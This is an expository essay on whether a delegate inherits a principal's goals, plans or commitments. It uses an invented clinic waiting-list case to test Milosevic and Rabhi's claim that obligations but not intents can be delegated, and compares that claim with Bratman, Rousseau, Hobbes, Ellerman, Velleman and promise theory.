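# Can intent be delegated? Whether a delegate inherits a principal's goals, plans or commitments

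## What delegation hands over, and what inheriting an intent could mean

An agent delegates when it hands a task to another agent and relies on that agent to carry it out. An agent here is anything that can take on a task and choose steps towards completing it, whether a person, an organisation, or an AI system that plans and uses software tools on someone's behalf. The agent that hands over the task is the principal, and the one that receives it is the delegate. A delegate that passes on part of the task becomes the principal of the next delegate, and a series of such hand-overs is a delegation chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), allows for a person delegating to an AI agent, and for an AI agent delegating to another AI agent or to a person.

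On their account, delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a task, and their definition of good delegation includes "clarity of intent". That leaves open what happens to the intent itself. People readily say that a new manager has "inherited" the aims of the director who appointed him. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this is ever literally true, and *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026), a paper on how to build systems of cooperating AI agents, denies it outright. They disagree partly because "intent" and "inherit" each have several meanings.

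### A clinic's waiting list

An invented case helps to distinguish them. A clinic director asks a manager to cut a waiting list from 500 patients to 400 by March without delaying urgent cases. She wants this because an inspection is due. The manager decides to open extra evening sessions and to find out which patients no longer need an appointment. He gives both jobs to an AI scheduling agent, which fills the sessions itself and gives the other job to a second AI agent, with instructions to message the non-urgent patients, ask whether they still want to be seen, and report the replies. Nobody tells either agent about the inspection.

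| Party | Wants | Plans | Owes | May do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | A good inspection and, for its sake, a list of 400 by March with no urgent case delayed | Have the manager see to it, and check progress in February | To the clinic's board: the reduction she promised | Set the target, change it, or withdraw the task |
| Manager | A list of 400 by March with no urgent case delayed | Evening sessions, plus a check on who still needs to be seen | To the director: the result, and care over urgent cases | Open sessions, pay overtime, use the scheduling agent |
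| Scheduling agent | Full evening sessions and a shorter list | Book the longest-waiting patients first; pass the checking on | To the manager: the two jobs he gave it | Read the list and book non-urgent appointments |
| Second AI agent | A reply from every patient it contacts | Send a message, wait a week, send a reminder | To the scheduling agent: a report of the replies | Message patients, but not book or remove anyone |

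For the two AI agents, "wants" is shorthand for the result the system's behaviour tends towards, and "owes" is shorthand for the work its instructions assign. The table leaves open whether an AI system can have an intention or owe anybody anything.

The columns change at different rates from row to row. The inspection, the reason for the whole exercise, appears only in the director's row. The figure of 400 is unchanged in the manager's row, becomes "a shorter list" in the next and is absent from the last. Permissions shrink at every step. The condition about urgent cases is still present in the last row, but mostly as a limit on what the AI agents may touch, so they could respect it without having anything that resembles concern for urgent patients.

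### Intention as a settled plan

The table has no column headed "intends" because an intention covers more than one column. It is an agent's settled commitment to a goal and, usually, to a plan for reaching it. The account of intention that has most influenced work on AI agents comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman treats intention as a state in its own right and identifies it by the role it plays in planning ahead. Many philosophers before him had tried to explain intention in terms of desire and belief, so that intending to catch a train would mean wanting to catch it and believing that you will.

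An intention settles a question about what to do. Once the manager has decided on evening sessions, he stops asking whether to hold them, even if Saturday sessions looked just as good. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman points out that people often settle on plans in advance, sometimes by choosing between conflicting options they find equally attractive. Desire alone couldn't settle such a choice, so deciding must add something.

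It also raises new questions and rules out some answers to them. The manager's plan is partial, because he intends to hold evening sessions but has no staff for them. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) describes a demand for means-end coherence, under which a planner has to fill in such gaps with at least as many sub-plans as he believes the plan now requires. A planner's plans must also fit with one another and with what he believes. If the manager has already arranged staff training for Friday evenings, Friday is ruled out before he weighs the remaining options in the ordinary way. When the first evening arrives, the intention normally controls what he does.

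Finally, Bratman calls resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention. An intention can still be revoked. The manager has to think again if he comes to believe that evening sessions are impossible, but not if he learns of one more point in their favour. Bratman gives an example between these extremes, in which someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. Thinking again takes time and can unsettle other plans that depend on the first. So it may be reasonable for people to go ahead with a plan they would have dropped on reflection, provided that their general habits about when to reconsider serve them well in the long run. Bratman contrasts this with Donald Davidson's remark that a present intention is like an "interim report", which no longer counts once the facts behind it turn out to be wrong.

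People need intentions of this kind for two reasons. They have limited time to deliberate, so it helps to do some of the thinking in advance, and they have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Stability is especially awkward for a delegate, because somebody who takes over a plan needs some disposition about when to reopen it, and instructions rarely supply one. The director, for example, never told the manager how bad the staffing would have to get before he should come back to her.

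Bratman's account has rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), some followers of Elizabeth Anscombe deny that intending is a mental state at all. For them, to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it. Others hold that an intention is, or at least involves, a belief about what one is going to do. Hugh McCann objects that Bratman's account ends up with too many intention-like states, because it must distinguish intending a result from merely "endeavouring" to bring it about. A more basic objection is that a theory about planning may not explain why a person who acts on the spur of the moment still acts intentionally. These objections are serious for the planning account as a complete theory of intention, but they matter less here, because delegated work is planned work and a delegate usually receives a partial plan with gaps to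 fill. The account also has a long history in computer science. According to Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), it became a foundation of the belief-desire-intention models, in which programmers represent what a software agent takes to be true, what it would like to bring about and what it has settled on doing.

### Resolve, debt and permission

A goal is the outcome an agent is trying to bring about, and a plan is the set of steps it intends to take to get there. The director and the manager share a goal (400 patients by March, urgent cases unharmed), but their plans have almost no steps in common, since hers is to ask him and his involves rosters and a piece of software.

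"Commitment" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An internal commitment is an agent's own resolve to pursue a goal, and it forms part of the agent's intention. A social commitment is something one agent owes another, which outsiders can observe and record. *Commitments in multiagent systems*, by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, distinguishes the two with the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline has committed itself to all 120 passengers, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It expects some not to turn up, and compensates people if too many do. Singh accepts that a cooperative party will generally adopt the goal that matches its commitment, and that the commitment is then more likely to be effective. His example supports the narrower claim that a social commitment can exist without the matching goal. An agent can also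 have a goal without having promised anyone to pursue it.

Authority is the permission or power to act on a principal's behalf, and it can be limited in many ways. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may access, describes delegation that holds only under stated conditions, for a set period, with the approval of several principals, or for a fixed number of further hand-overs. The clinic could let the second agent message patients until March and forbid it to pass the work on. These limits don't change the agent's goal. A delegate can have a goal without the authority to pursue it, or have authority that it never uses.

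Authority also differs from ownership. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a scheme for giving AI agents verifiable identities, in which ownership ties an agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right that the owner can revoke before it expires. Ferreira draws the line slightly differently. He defines the owner as whoever keeps the agent running and can shut it down, and the principal as whoever holds the mandate, the revocable authorisation under which the agent acts. These can be different parties. A software company might run the clinic's scheduling agent while the clinic holds the mandate. In a chain, the party that assigns work may also differ from the principal it is done for. The second agent takes its instructions from the scheduling agent but ultimately works for the clinic.

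### Four meanings of "inherit"

The claim that the manager inherits the director's intent could mean at least four things. This working division is for clarity, and none of the authors above draws it in this form.

On the most literal reading, the delegate comes to share the principal's own mental state. The director's resolve to shorten the list would itself guide what the manager does, and the manager would act on it without forming an intention of his own.

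On a weaker reading, inheriting an intent requires only that the delegate's intention have the same content as the principal's. The manager has his own intention, but he intends the same thing as the director. The match can be partial, and here it covers the goal but leaves out most of the plan. How closely the intentions match also depends on how finely one describes their content. Some philosophers hold that an intention is always an intention to do something. On that view, the director intends to get the list cut and the manager intends to cut it, so the contents of their intentions differ slightly.

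Inheriting an intent can also mean tracking it, so that the delegate's state changes when the principal's does. Suppose the inspectors postpone their visit and the director relaxes the target to 420. The manager inherits her intent in this sense if his own target moves as well. The link may run through an ordinary email, but it must be reliable, meaning that his target would also have moved to 380 if she had chosen that figure.

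Delegation can also involve binding, in which the principal's commitment comes to bind the delegate. Suppose the director has promised the board a list of 400. If her promise also binds the manager, he has to answer for the result whatever he privately thinks of it. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, counts delegation among the basic operations on a social commitment and defines it as a shift of the debtor's role to another agent. In most workplaces, that role doesn't fully shift. The director still answers to the board after she has spoken to the manager, and he answers to her. Heim, in *Commitments in Groups and Commitments of Groups*, separates the content of a commitment from its holder, the party to whom it is owed. In those terms, the clinic now has two commitments with the same content but different holders.

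The answers can differ within a single case. Suppose two doctors resign in January, and the manager quietly gives up on 400 but keeps the sessions running for appearance's sake. The content of his goal no longer matches the director's, but he is still obligated to the director. A receptionist who overhears the target and resolves to help has a goal with the matching content, but nobody can hold her to it. The second AI agent never had a goal about the length of the list. Yet if the scheduling agent rewrites its instructions every time the manager changes his, its work will track his wishes closely without sharing their content. Software can also share the content of a goal without tracking changes to it. Suppose the manager's original instruction to the scheduling agent had included the figure of 400. If the director relaxed the target to 420 one Monday and told the manager, who forgot to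 update the agent, the agent would have matched the director's goal until that Monday and then failed to follow the change.

None of these stories shows whether one and the same state ever passes from one party to another. Someone who thinks it can may say that the manager had the director's own intention until January. A sceptic will reply that the manager had a separate intention all along. Both can agree on everything the manager did and when he did it, so their dispute must be about what makes an intention someone's own.

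### Why the question matters

Which of these senses holds affects autonomy, accountability and coordination. A delegate that acts directly on its principal's intention may have no decision of its own left to make, and it's then unclear in what sense the action is the delegate's. Tomašev and colleagues have a related worry about AI agents that carry out any instruction that doesn't trip a safety rule. They argue that this lets small mismatches of intent spread through a long chain, because no agent questions them. Accountability becomes harder to settle if, for example, a patient whose case has become urgent misses the second agent's message and waits an extra month. The director and the manager can both truthfully say that they intended no such thing. For Ferreira, answerability runs through the mandate to the principal for as long as the mandate is in force, whether or not anyone intended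 the harm. Coordination is also affected, because commitments make people's behaviour predictable enough for others to plan around, as Michael observes in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*. The director has an inspection to plan, and the assurance she needs depends on what might go wrong. She needs delegates that adjust to her changing intentions if she expects to revise the target, but an obligation that outlasts the manager's enthusiasm is more useful if she fears he will lose heart.

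## The claim that intent cannot be delegated

Zoran Milosevic and Fethi Rabhi, computer scientists at the University of New South Wales, hold that one agent can delegate an obligation to another but never an intent. They argue for this in a short passage of *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*. Most of the paper catalogues 46 design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common problems in building AI systems. Milosevic and Rabhi discuss intent because they want to track who is responsible for what when people and AI agents work together.

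They give an intent three parts: a goal, a plan for reaching it, and "commitment readiness", the agent's willingness to pursue the plan. They cite a 1990 paper by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque for this definition. All three parts are internal to a single agent, which may be a person or an AI system. Other agents can only infer them from what that agent does.

An obligation, by contrast, is external, like the social commitments that Singh describes, and its holder can pass it on. When a principal delegates, the obligation passes to the delegate but the intent does not. The delegate may form its own intent, which may lead it to commit to meeting the obligation, but according to Milosevic and Rabhi it cannot simply "inherit" the principal's goals, plans and commitment. Neither the intent nor the commitment is guaranteed, since the clinic manager still owed the director a list of 400 after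 he had privately given up on it.

### Burdens, permits and embargoes

The idea that an obligation can move comes from the ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Open distributed processing — Reference model — Enterprise language* (2015). Open distributed processing refers to software that runs across many computers and often several organisations. The enterprise language is a vocabulary for specifying what each participant in such a system should do. It treats the participants as a community of people, organisations and software that exists to meet an objective. An agreement governs the community and gives its members roles.

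Members carry deontic tokens, which are records that constrain what their holder does ("deontic" means about duties and permissions). Exactly one member holds each token at any time. The examples in the table come from Milosevic and Rabhi's design for software that matches patients with clinical trials.

| Token | What it states | Effect on the holder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | An obligation | Makes an action more urgent | The physician must make the enrolment decision |
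| Permit | A permission | Enables an action that requires it | The matching agent may assess a patient's eligibility |
| Embargo | A prohibition | Inhibits an action | No AI agent may make the final decision |

Members add, remove and pass on tokens through speech acts, a term from linguistics for actions that change people's obligations by taking place. *Using DSLs to manage consistency in long-lived enterprise language specifications* (Linington, Milosevic and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a purchase, which obliges the seller to supply the goods and the buyer to pay for them. Delegation works similarly. *Enterprise Design, Operations and Computing with AI Agents* (Milosevic and Dejanović, 2024) states that the holder of a burden must try to discharge it, either by doing the work itself or by engaging another member to take over the burden.

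At the clinic, the manager would hold a burden to cut the list to 400 by March. He would give the scheduling agent a burden to fill the evening sessions and a permit to book non-urgent appointments, and an embargo would stop the second AI agent from removing anyone from the list. The burdens would specify little about method. Linington and colleagues point out that many courses of action might discharge an obligation, and that the obligation does not determine which one its holder should take. They also allow for an intermediary that passes on one of these tokens without interpreting it, much as a courier delivers a sealed contract. An agent could therefore pass an obligation down a chain without knowing what the obligation was for.

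The standard has no token for intentions. Its nearest concept is an "objective", an intended effect expressed as preferences about future states. Milosevic and Dejanović say that parties can have intentions, but "party" is the standard's term for people and for bodies with some of the rights and duties of a person. This leaves open whether software could have intentions. Milosevic and Rabhi's account of intent is therefore their addition to the standard and doesn't have its authority.

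### The clinical-trial example

Milosevic and Rabhi note that clinical trials miss their enrolment targets 80% of the time, while many eligible patients never hear of them. In their design, a consent manager (a software component) has the burden of verifying that the patient has agreed to share her data. An embargo bars anyone from reading her record without that consent. Once she consents, one agent extracts the relevant data, and others put the trials' entry criteria into a usable form and compare them with her profile. The matching agent has a permit to assess her eligibility and a burden to explain its recommendations. A physician has the burden of deciding whether to enrol her.

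They then describe two intents. The matching agent intends to find the best trials for the patient. Its goal is to identify the best matches, its plan is to search and rank, and its commitment is to keep searching. The physician intends to ensure safe and appropriate enrolment. Her goal is the patient's welfare, her plan is a clinical evaluation, and her commitment is to exercise professional judgement. The burden of deciding can pass from one physician to another as staffing changes, but each physician's intent to keep patients safe remains her own, and she cannot transfer it to a colleague or an AI agent.

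This comparison is weak support for the thesis. The matching agent and the physician do different jobs, and neither has delegated their job to the other, so one would expect their intents to differ even if agents could freely delegate intents. A proper test needs a principal and a delegate working on the same task.

The change of physician comes closer. Suppose that one physician goes on leave and a colleague takes over her patients. The colleague already intends to keep patients safe, because of her training and conscience. So the burden can pass to her without any intent passing with it, which is part of what Milosevic and Rabhi want to show. But because she already had this intent, the case doesn't show that she couldn't have inherited it. A better test would be a case where the first physician had decided to enrol a particular patient once a repeat blood test came back clear, and had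 left a note saying so. The colleague might reopen the question, or she might wait for the test and enrol the patient if it was clear. The example doesn't include the handover of a partly completed plan like this one.

### What the formulas say

Milosevic and Rabhi restate their position in four formulas. The first two define an agent's intent as $\text{Intent}_A(g, p, c)$, where $A$ is the agent, $g$ its goal, $p$ its plan and $c$ its commitment readiness, and a commitment as a relation between an agent and an obligation, which takes the form of a burden token. The formula for non-transferability amounts to $\text{Intent}_A \not\equiv \text{Intent}_B$, meaning that the intents of any two agents are not equivalent. Under the remaining formula, one agent can delegate any obligation to another.

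Even if two agents' intents are not equivalent, it does not follow that intent cannot be transferred. The formula compares the intents that two agents have, whereas a transfer happens between them over time. If $A$ could pass her whole intent to $B$ and keep nothing, their intents would differ afterwards and the formula would still hold. Similarly, each burden token has exactly one holder, so two agents never hold the same one, yet tokens are transferable.

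Two agents can also have equivalent intents without any transfer. Two physicians who have never met may both want to enrol only patients who can take part safely, follow the same evaluation procedure, and be equally determined to see it through. Their goals, plans and readiness then match, so on Milosevic and Rabhi's own definition their intents appear to be equivalent, which makes the formula false.

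Defenders of the claim that intent cannot be delegated could reply that the principal's intent and the delegate's belong to different people and so are never literally the same. This makes the claim true but trivial, since no two people have the same headache in that sense, however alike the headaches feel. Even if the claim is true in this sense, a delegate could still have an intent exactly like the principal's, and have it because of the principal.

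The claim about obligations is also too strong. The clinical-trial system itself forbids AI agents to make the final enrolment decision, so the physician cannot pass that burden to the matching agent. Milosevic and Dejanović allow an agent to delegate further only if the principal has authorised it. Some obligations can pass to some recipients under certain conditions, which the token system exists largely to enforce.

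ISO/IEC explains in a technical note in the standard that people speak only informally of transferring a token. More precisely, a speech act destroys the token that one member holds and creates a new one with the same contents for another. So an obligation isn't literally transferred either. If replacing an obligation with a matching one counts as a transfer, then so should a principal giving up an intent and the delegate forming one with the same content.

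The real difference between a burden and an intention is how the delegate acquires it. Where the community's rules allow it, a speech act is enough to put the delegate under a burden, but the principal can't make the delegate intend the result just by saying something, because the delegate still has to make up its mind. This is probably what Milosevic and Rabhi mean when they write that agents pursue objectives through their own reasoning. This point is easier to defend than their formula. It is plausible for people but less obviously true of software, because an engineer may be able to set a program's goals directly.

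### Autonomy, and where the matching agent got its goal

Milosevic and Rabhi say that their principle "preserves the autonomy essential to genuine agency". That is a reason to want the principle to be true, but it doesn't show that it is. A hospital may want its physicians to judge each enrolment for themselves, yet some may just sign whatever their predecessor recommended. Perhaps Milosevic and Rabhi mean that, by definition, only something that pursues objectives through its own reasoning is a genuine agent. The principle would then hold for every genuine agent, but we would need to know which delegates are genuine agents before we could apply it.

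By Milosevic and Rabhi's own account, many AI systems do not set their own goals. They use "LLM Agent" for a program that relies on a large language model to carry out a specific task, such as extracting data or checking a form, and "Agentic AI" for a system that formulates goals and adapts its strategy. They say LLM Agents "lack agency" because these programs only carry out assigned tasks. Eleven of the 46 patterns are of the LLM Agent type. The passage on intent covers only people and Agentic AI, although a footnote adds that LLM Agents can count as a simplified form of Agentic AI.

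It is therefore unclear whether the thesis covers the simplest AI delegates. The consent manager in the clinical-trial system is an LLM Agent that holds a burden. If it has no agency, presumably it forms no intent of its own when it receives the burden, and it has no autonomy for the principle to preserve. It doesn't inherit the hospital's intent either. The case supports Milosevic and Rabhi in one respect, since it shows that something can hold an obligation without intending anything. But it doesn't fit their account of a delegate that responds to an obligation by forming its own intent. Ferreira allows for such cases by distinguishing a delegated agent from a "delegated system", which holds a mandate but doesn't meet his minimum conditions for being an agent.

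The matching agent is a harder case. Milosevic and Rabhi class it as Agentic AI, which they describe as determining its own goals. Yet its goal of finding suitable trials for a patient is also what its designers built it to do, so the agent probably didn't arrive at that goal independently. Milosevic and Dejanović say more directly that creators design AI agents to achieve specific goals. RM-ODP's *The ODP Enterprise Language*, a short overview of the standard, says that a community's contract can express common goals as well as responsibilities, so the language can at least be used to state a goal that several members share.

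A defender of the claim can grant that the agent's goal came from the designers and still deny that they transferred an intent. The designers might chiefly have wanted to sell a product, which the agent doesn't want. The agent also does some planning of its own, because nobody tells it in advance how to weigh a particular patient's history against a particular trial. These points show that the agent hasn't taken over everything the designers had in mind. But the content of its goal came from them, and there is no sign that it had any chance to refuse. If they reconfigured it to favour trials near the patient's home, its goal would presumably change too. This is much closer to inheritance than Milosevic and Rabhi's wording suggests.

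Ferreira takes a more moderate view than Milosevic and Rabhi, though he agrees with them that an agent's intentions are its own. In his account, the agent forms these intentions by translating its mandate, and they may or may not match what the principal meant. A mismatch is a fault in the delegation, and it carries forward into the agent's later behaviour. The clinic's target of 400 was lost in much this way.

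### Why a record should follow obligations

The best reply on Milosevic and Rabhi's behalf appeals to what others can observe, so it needs no theory of intent. A hospital that wants to know who was responsible for an enrolment can't observe what the physician or the matching agent intended. It can find out whether the patient consented, who held the burden of deciding, and whether an AI agent tried to decide instead. Milosevic and Rabhi turn checks like these into properties that software can verify while the system runs. For instance, nobody may read a patient's data until the consent burden has been discharged, and every action must trace back through a chain of permits to an identifiable person or organisation. None of the properties refers to intent. If accountability can rest only on what others can observe, a record of delegation should track obligations and shouldn't be presented as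 showing that a purpose passed intact from one agent to the next.

According to Ferreira, caution is also warranted because the principal sees only traces of an AI agent's activity, and those traces can differ from the agent's true state. An entry reading "intent transferred" would not be evidence of that state, though it would look like it.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that works only on observable actions. It intercepts each action an AI agent attempts, reduces it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects, and checks the result against a set of rules. The language model plays no part in the decision. Some permissions carry obligations. For example, an agent may install software on a company's machine on condition that it notifies the chief information security officer, and the prototype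 sets a deadline for the notification and escalates the matter if the agent misses it. A log records each decision and the rule behind it. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each check took less than 10 milliseconds, so this kind of record-keeping need not slow an agent down much. The measurements don't show whether it makes a real organisation more accountable.

This is good advice about what to record, but it doesn't prove that intent is non-transferable, since intent could transfer without anyone being able to check. The advice is also limited in practice. If a physician approves every recommendation within two seconds, the tokens will still show that she discharged her burden of making the enrolment decision. A physician was given that burden so that someone would care whether the patient was safe, and no token records whether she did. Milosevic and Rabhi ask for design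 patterns that support modelling intent as well as delegating obligations, so they apparently don't think an organisation can learn everything it needs to know from obligations alone.

### Which kind of inheritance the argument addresses

The argument establishes only one of the four meanings of "inherit", binding, and only for communities whose members accept the rules. In those communities, an obligation that began with the principal can bind a delegate regardless of what the delegate intends.

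Milosevic and Rabhi reject the most literal meaning of delegating intent, that a delegate shares the principal's own mental state. Their conclusion follows almost immediately if an intent is defined as the internal state of one agent. But anyone who believes that one person can act directly on another's intention will dispute that definition, and they defend it with little beyond their appeal to autonomy.

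They give no good reason to rule out a match in content, because the formula that would exclude it fails for the two like-minded physicians. They also don't discuss tracking. A delegate could form its own intent, in their sense, and still revise it whenever the principal had a change of mind.

Even when delegation binds the delegate, the principal remains responsible. *Overlaying Governance* starts from contract law, where delegation means transferring contractual duties, and builds a similar model for AI agents. But ISO/IEC holds parties responsible for what their agents do, and when an agent makes a commitment on a principal's behalf, the obligation falls on the principal. Milosevic and Dejanović call the party at the start of a chain of delegations "the root of accountability". A hospital could therefore give software the burden of verifying consent and still be accountable to the patient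 if the software failed to check.

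## Three further arguments that an agent's will is its own

Other writers have reached conclusions similar to Milosevic and Rabhi's on different grounds, drawn from political philosophy, the philosophy of action and a theory of how computers cooperate. Their arguments don't all rule out the same kind of inheritance.

### Rousseau and Hobbes on representation

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that a people cannot hand its sovereignty to a ruler, because it can transmit power but not will (Book II, chapter 1). By sovereignty he means the exercise of the general will, the will that citizens have in common for the good of all.

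Rousseau's reasoning is mostly about what happens after the hand-over. A ruler may want what the people want on a given day, but Rousseau thinks this agreement cannot last, because one man's will tends to favour some people over others, whereas the general will tends towards equality. The people can say they want what the ruler wants now, but not that they will want whatever he wants tomorrow, since Rousseau finds it absurd for a will to bind itself for the future. He also argues that a people that promised simply to obey would cease to be a people.

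Rousseau accepts that a ruler's will can match the people's in content for a while, but he denies that it can reliably keep matching it. He also denies that ruler and people literally share one will. In a later chapter on deputies, he writes that a will is either the same will or a different one, with nothing in between. He thinks a people cannot bind itself to a ruler's future decisions, but he accepts officials who owe the people their service.

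The point about tracking depends on a conflict between private interest and the common good, so it is weaker outside politics. The clinic manager may dislike paying overtime, so his target may gradually diverge from the director's. That is a good reason for her to check on him in February, but it doesn't show that his target can't follow hers. Rousseau himself lets a people delegate executive power, which only applies the laws, and the manager's job is closer to that than to lawmaking.

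Thomas Hobbes had already described a kind of representation that doesn't require transferring a will. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), an "actor" speaks or acts for an "author", and the author owns what the actor does because he authorised it. An agreement the actor makes binds the author as if he had made it himself, but only if it falls within the actor's authority. Hobbes also allows an overseer to represent a bridge, though the overseer's authority has to come from the bridge's owners or the state because a bridge can't authorise anybody. Since a bridge has no will, representing something cannot consist in receiving its will.

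Hobbes's rule makes a delegate's authorised acts binding on the principal. If the manager has the authority to hire a temporary doctor and does so, the clinic has to pay her. The law has similar rules for attributing acts, and sometimes states of mind, to a principal. Hobbes's rule doesn't settle whether a principal's commitments bind the delegate, such as whether the director's promise to the board binds the manager. Hobbes can therefore agree with Rousseau that each person's will remains their own. They disagree about whether government needs anything more than authorisation.

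### The hired accomplice

The economist Murray Rothbard argues against slavery contracts on the ground that nobody can part with his will. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), he points out that someone who obeys a master willingly is not yet a slave, and that once he changes his mind only force can keep him at work. A person can give away his goods or work for somebody else today, but he cannot surrender control over his future choices. Rothbard applies this to ordinary contracts too. A film actor who takes an advance for an appearance and fails to turn up must return the money, but nobody may force him to perform.

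David Ellerman, also an economist, takes the argument further in *Property and Contract in Economics* (1992). He imagines a businessman who hires a worker and rents a van, both for ordinary purposes, and later decides to use them to rob a bank. The van's owner, who knew nothing about the robbery, is innocent. The worker, who knowingly took part, can't plead that he had only sold his labour and that the buyer alone was responsible for its use. A court will treat him as an accomplice. Ellerman infers that a person cannot transfer responsible action as he can transfer the use of a van, but can only cooperate, which makes both parties responsible.

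A worker is as responsible for what he does when the work is lawful as when it is unlawful. Ellerman concludes that the employment contract is invalid, because it treats labour as something an employer can buy and use like a van. He also concludes that the people who work in a firm should own it. Rothbard accepts the premise that a person's will is his own but does not object to wage labour.

The obvious reply is that contracts transfer rights and duties, not wills. When the manager joined the clinic, he gave it a claim to some of his time and took on certain duties. Nobody supposed that he had also transferred his ability to make choices. A person can owe work to an employer and still have to decide each morning whether to do it, so keeping his will doesn't make the contract invalid. This seems to answer Ellerman's conclusion about employment, and it means that an objection to slavery contracts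 needs a further premise about which rights people should be able to sell. But even if the reply is right, the accomplice is still guilty and the principal still hasn't taken over the delegate's will.

The example counts against only a strong version of the literal reading, in which the principal's intention replaces the delegate's and leaves him nothing to decide. The two intentions can still match in content. Both robbers intend the same robbery, the worker because his employer proposed it, and this shared purpose is a large part of why both are guilty. Rothbard's position also limits binding, since the manager might owe the clinic money for walking out but could never owe it forced labour. It has no bearing on tracking.

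Ellerman's argument applies to anyone who can knowingly take part in a crime, and it is unclear whether the clinic's AI agents can. If the scheduling agent can't, it is in the same position as the van, and the argument gives no reason to think its work is anyone's but its user's.

### Settling what someone else will do

The argument from the philosophy of action starts from Bratman's point that an intention settles a question about what to do. David Velleman draws a puzzle from this in *How to Share an Intention* (1997). Suppose the director intends that she and the manager will shorten the list. If that is partly up to him, she can't have settled it by making up her own mind. If she has settled it, it's hard to see what remains up to him. It seems to follow that she can settle, and therefore intend, only her own actions. Philosophers call this the own-action condition.

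If the argument holds, the director can intend to ask the manager to open evening sessions, to check his progress and to withdraw the task if he does badly, but she can't intend that he open them. He can intend to open them, but he can't intend that she ask him to. Their intentions would then never have exactly the same content, however well they worked together, and no single state could settle both what she did and what he did. This would rule out the literal reading of "inherit" and an exact match in content. The argument has no bearing on whether his intention changes when hers does, or on whether her promise binds him.

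Bratman answers the puzzle in *I Intend That We J* (1999), where "J" stands for any joint activity. He thinks I can settle a matter that depends on your choice if I can reliably predict how you will choose, perhaps because you'll choose that way once you know what I intend. The choice is still yours even if I can predict it. If the director knows from experience that the manager accepts reasonable targets, her decision can settle that the list will be cut. Similarly, posting a letter normally settles that it will arrive, even though several postal workers still have to do their jobs.

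On this view, whether a principal can intend a result depends on how predictable her delegates are, and a long chain is harder to predict. Suppose each of the clinic's three hand-overs goes as expected nine times out of ten, independently of the others. The director would then be right about the whole chain only about 73% of the time. At some point it would be more accurate to say that she hopes the patients will get their messages, or that she is trying to arrange it.

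Luca Ferrero rejects the own-action condition itself in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?* (2013). He argues that a person intends that something be the case, and that this need not be an action of her own. He thinks intending is essentially first-personal in the intender's role in seeing the thing through, not in what she intends. The director and the manager could then both intend that the list be down to 400 by March, each with a different part in bringing it about.

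Either reply makes a match in content possible again. I don't see how either one saves the literal reading, because Bratman's director is predicting a decision that the manager still has to make. But Velleman himself thinks that two people can literally share a single intention. In his proposal, one person says that she will act if the other will, the other says that he will too, and their two statements together settle what both of them do. Abraham Roth goes further and holds that one person can act directly on an intention that another has formed.

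### Promise theory

In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, the computer scientist Mark Burgess (2026) reviews promise theory, which he proposed in 2004 to describe CFEngine, a program for managing computers in data centres. CFEngine relies on autonomous agents that maintain their own machines according to a policy. Burgess thought existing logics of obligation misdescribed such agents by assuming that a command from elsewhere would succeed. Promise theory starts instead from the principle that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another. He means this as a statement about cause and effect. An agent controls only its own behaviour, so a promise about anybody else's is empty.

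The main definitions come from Bergstra and Burgess (2019), in *Promise Theory*. They apply to people, software and even door handles.

| Term | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | A possible outcome that an agent has selected from several | The manager decides on evening sessions |
| Promise | An intention that the agent has made known to others | He tells the director that he will hold them |
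| Imposition | An attempt to get another agent to cooperate without its prior consent | She emails him a target he wasn't expecting |
| Obligation | An imposition with a penalty for not complying | She adds that he will lose his bonus if he misses it |

One agent can influence another only if the sender $S$ promises to offer something, $b_S$, and the receiver $R$ promises to accept something, $b_R$. The influence is limited to the overlap, $b_S \cap b_R$. If the manager offers the scheduling agent sessions from Monday to Friday and the agent's booking software accepts only Monday to Thursday, the agent will fill four evenings a week, however often the manager repeats the instruction.

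This leads to what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, under which the agent receiving an offer has the final say over the outcome, just as a catcher can always let a thrown ball drop. In the clinic's chain, the manager is downstream of the director's target, the scheduling agent is downstream of the manager's instructions, and the second AI agent is downstream of the scheduling agent's. According to Burgess, a downstream agent interprets the intention it receives and then replaces it entirely with a promise of its own. Even if every agent acts in good faith, the promises at successive links can differ, as they did when the target of 400 became "a shorter list".

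Results travel the other way, from the second agent to the scheduling agent to the manager, and the director is downstream of them all. Bergstra and Burgess hold that the final recipient is ultimately responsible for securing the outcome, because she can look for a second supplier if the first one fails. If the director tells the board that the list will shrink provided the manager runs the sessions, her promise is incomplete. Burgess (2026) explains in *Quantitative Promise Theory* that she must also promise to obtain his help. The promise to the board remains hers, even if the board has never heard of the manager.

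Bergstra and Burgess insist that the principle is an observation about causes and not a moral judgement, and it is plausible only with that restriction. As a rule about blame it would be harsh, because patients are downstream too. In their example, a patient who doesn't take his pills bears the responsibility for not being cured. A patient who missed the second agent's message would be in much the same position, although he had no second scheduling agent to turn to.

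Promise theory rules out the literal reading, since every agent acts on promises it has made for itself. It also rules out a principal binding a delegate by its word alone. Burgess complains that many authors treat contracts as exchanges of obligations that the parties must fulfil, which he considers impossible for autonomous agents. Milosevic and Rabhi's speech acts bind only members who accept the community's rules, and Burgess would count that acceptance as a promise, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. For example, a manager who has signed an employment contract has promised in advance to accept certain instructions.

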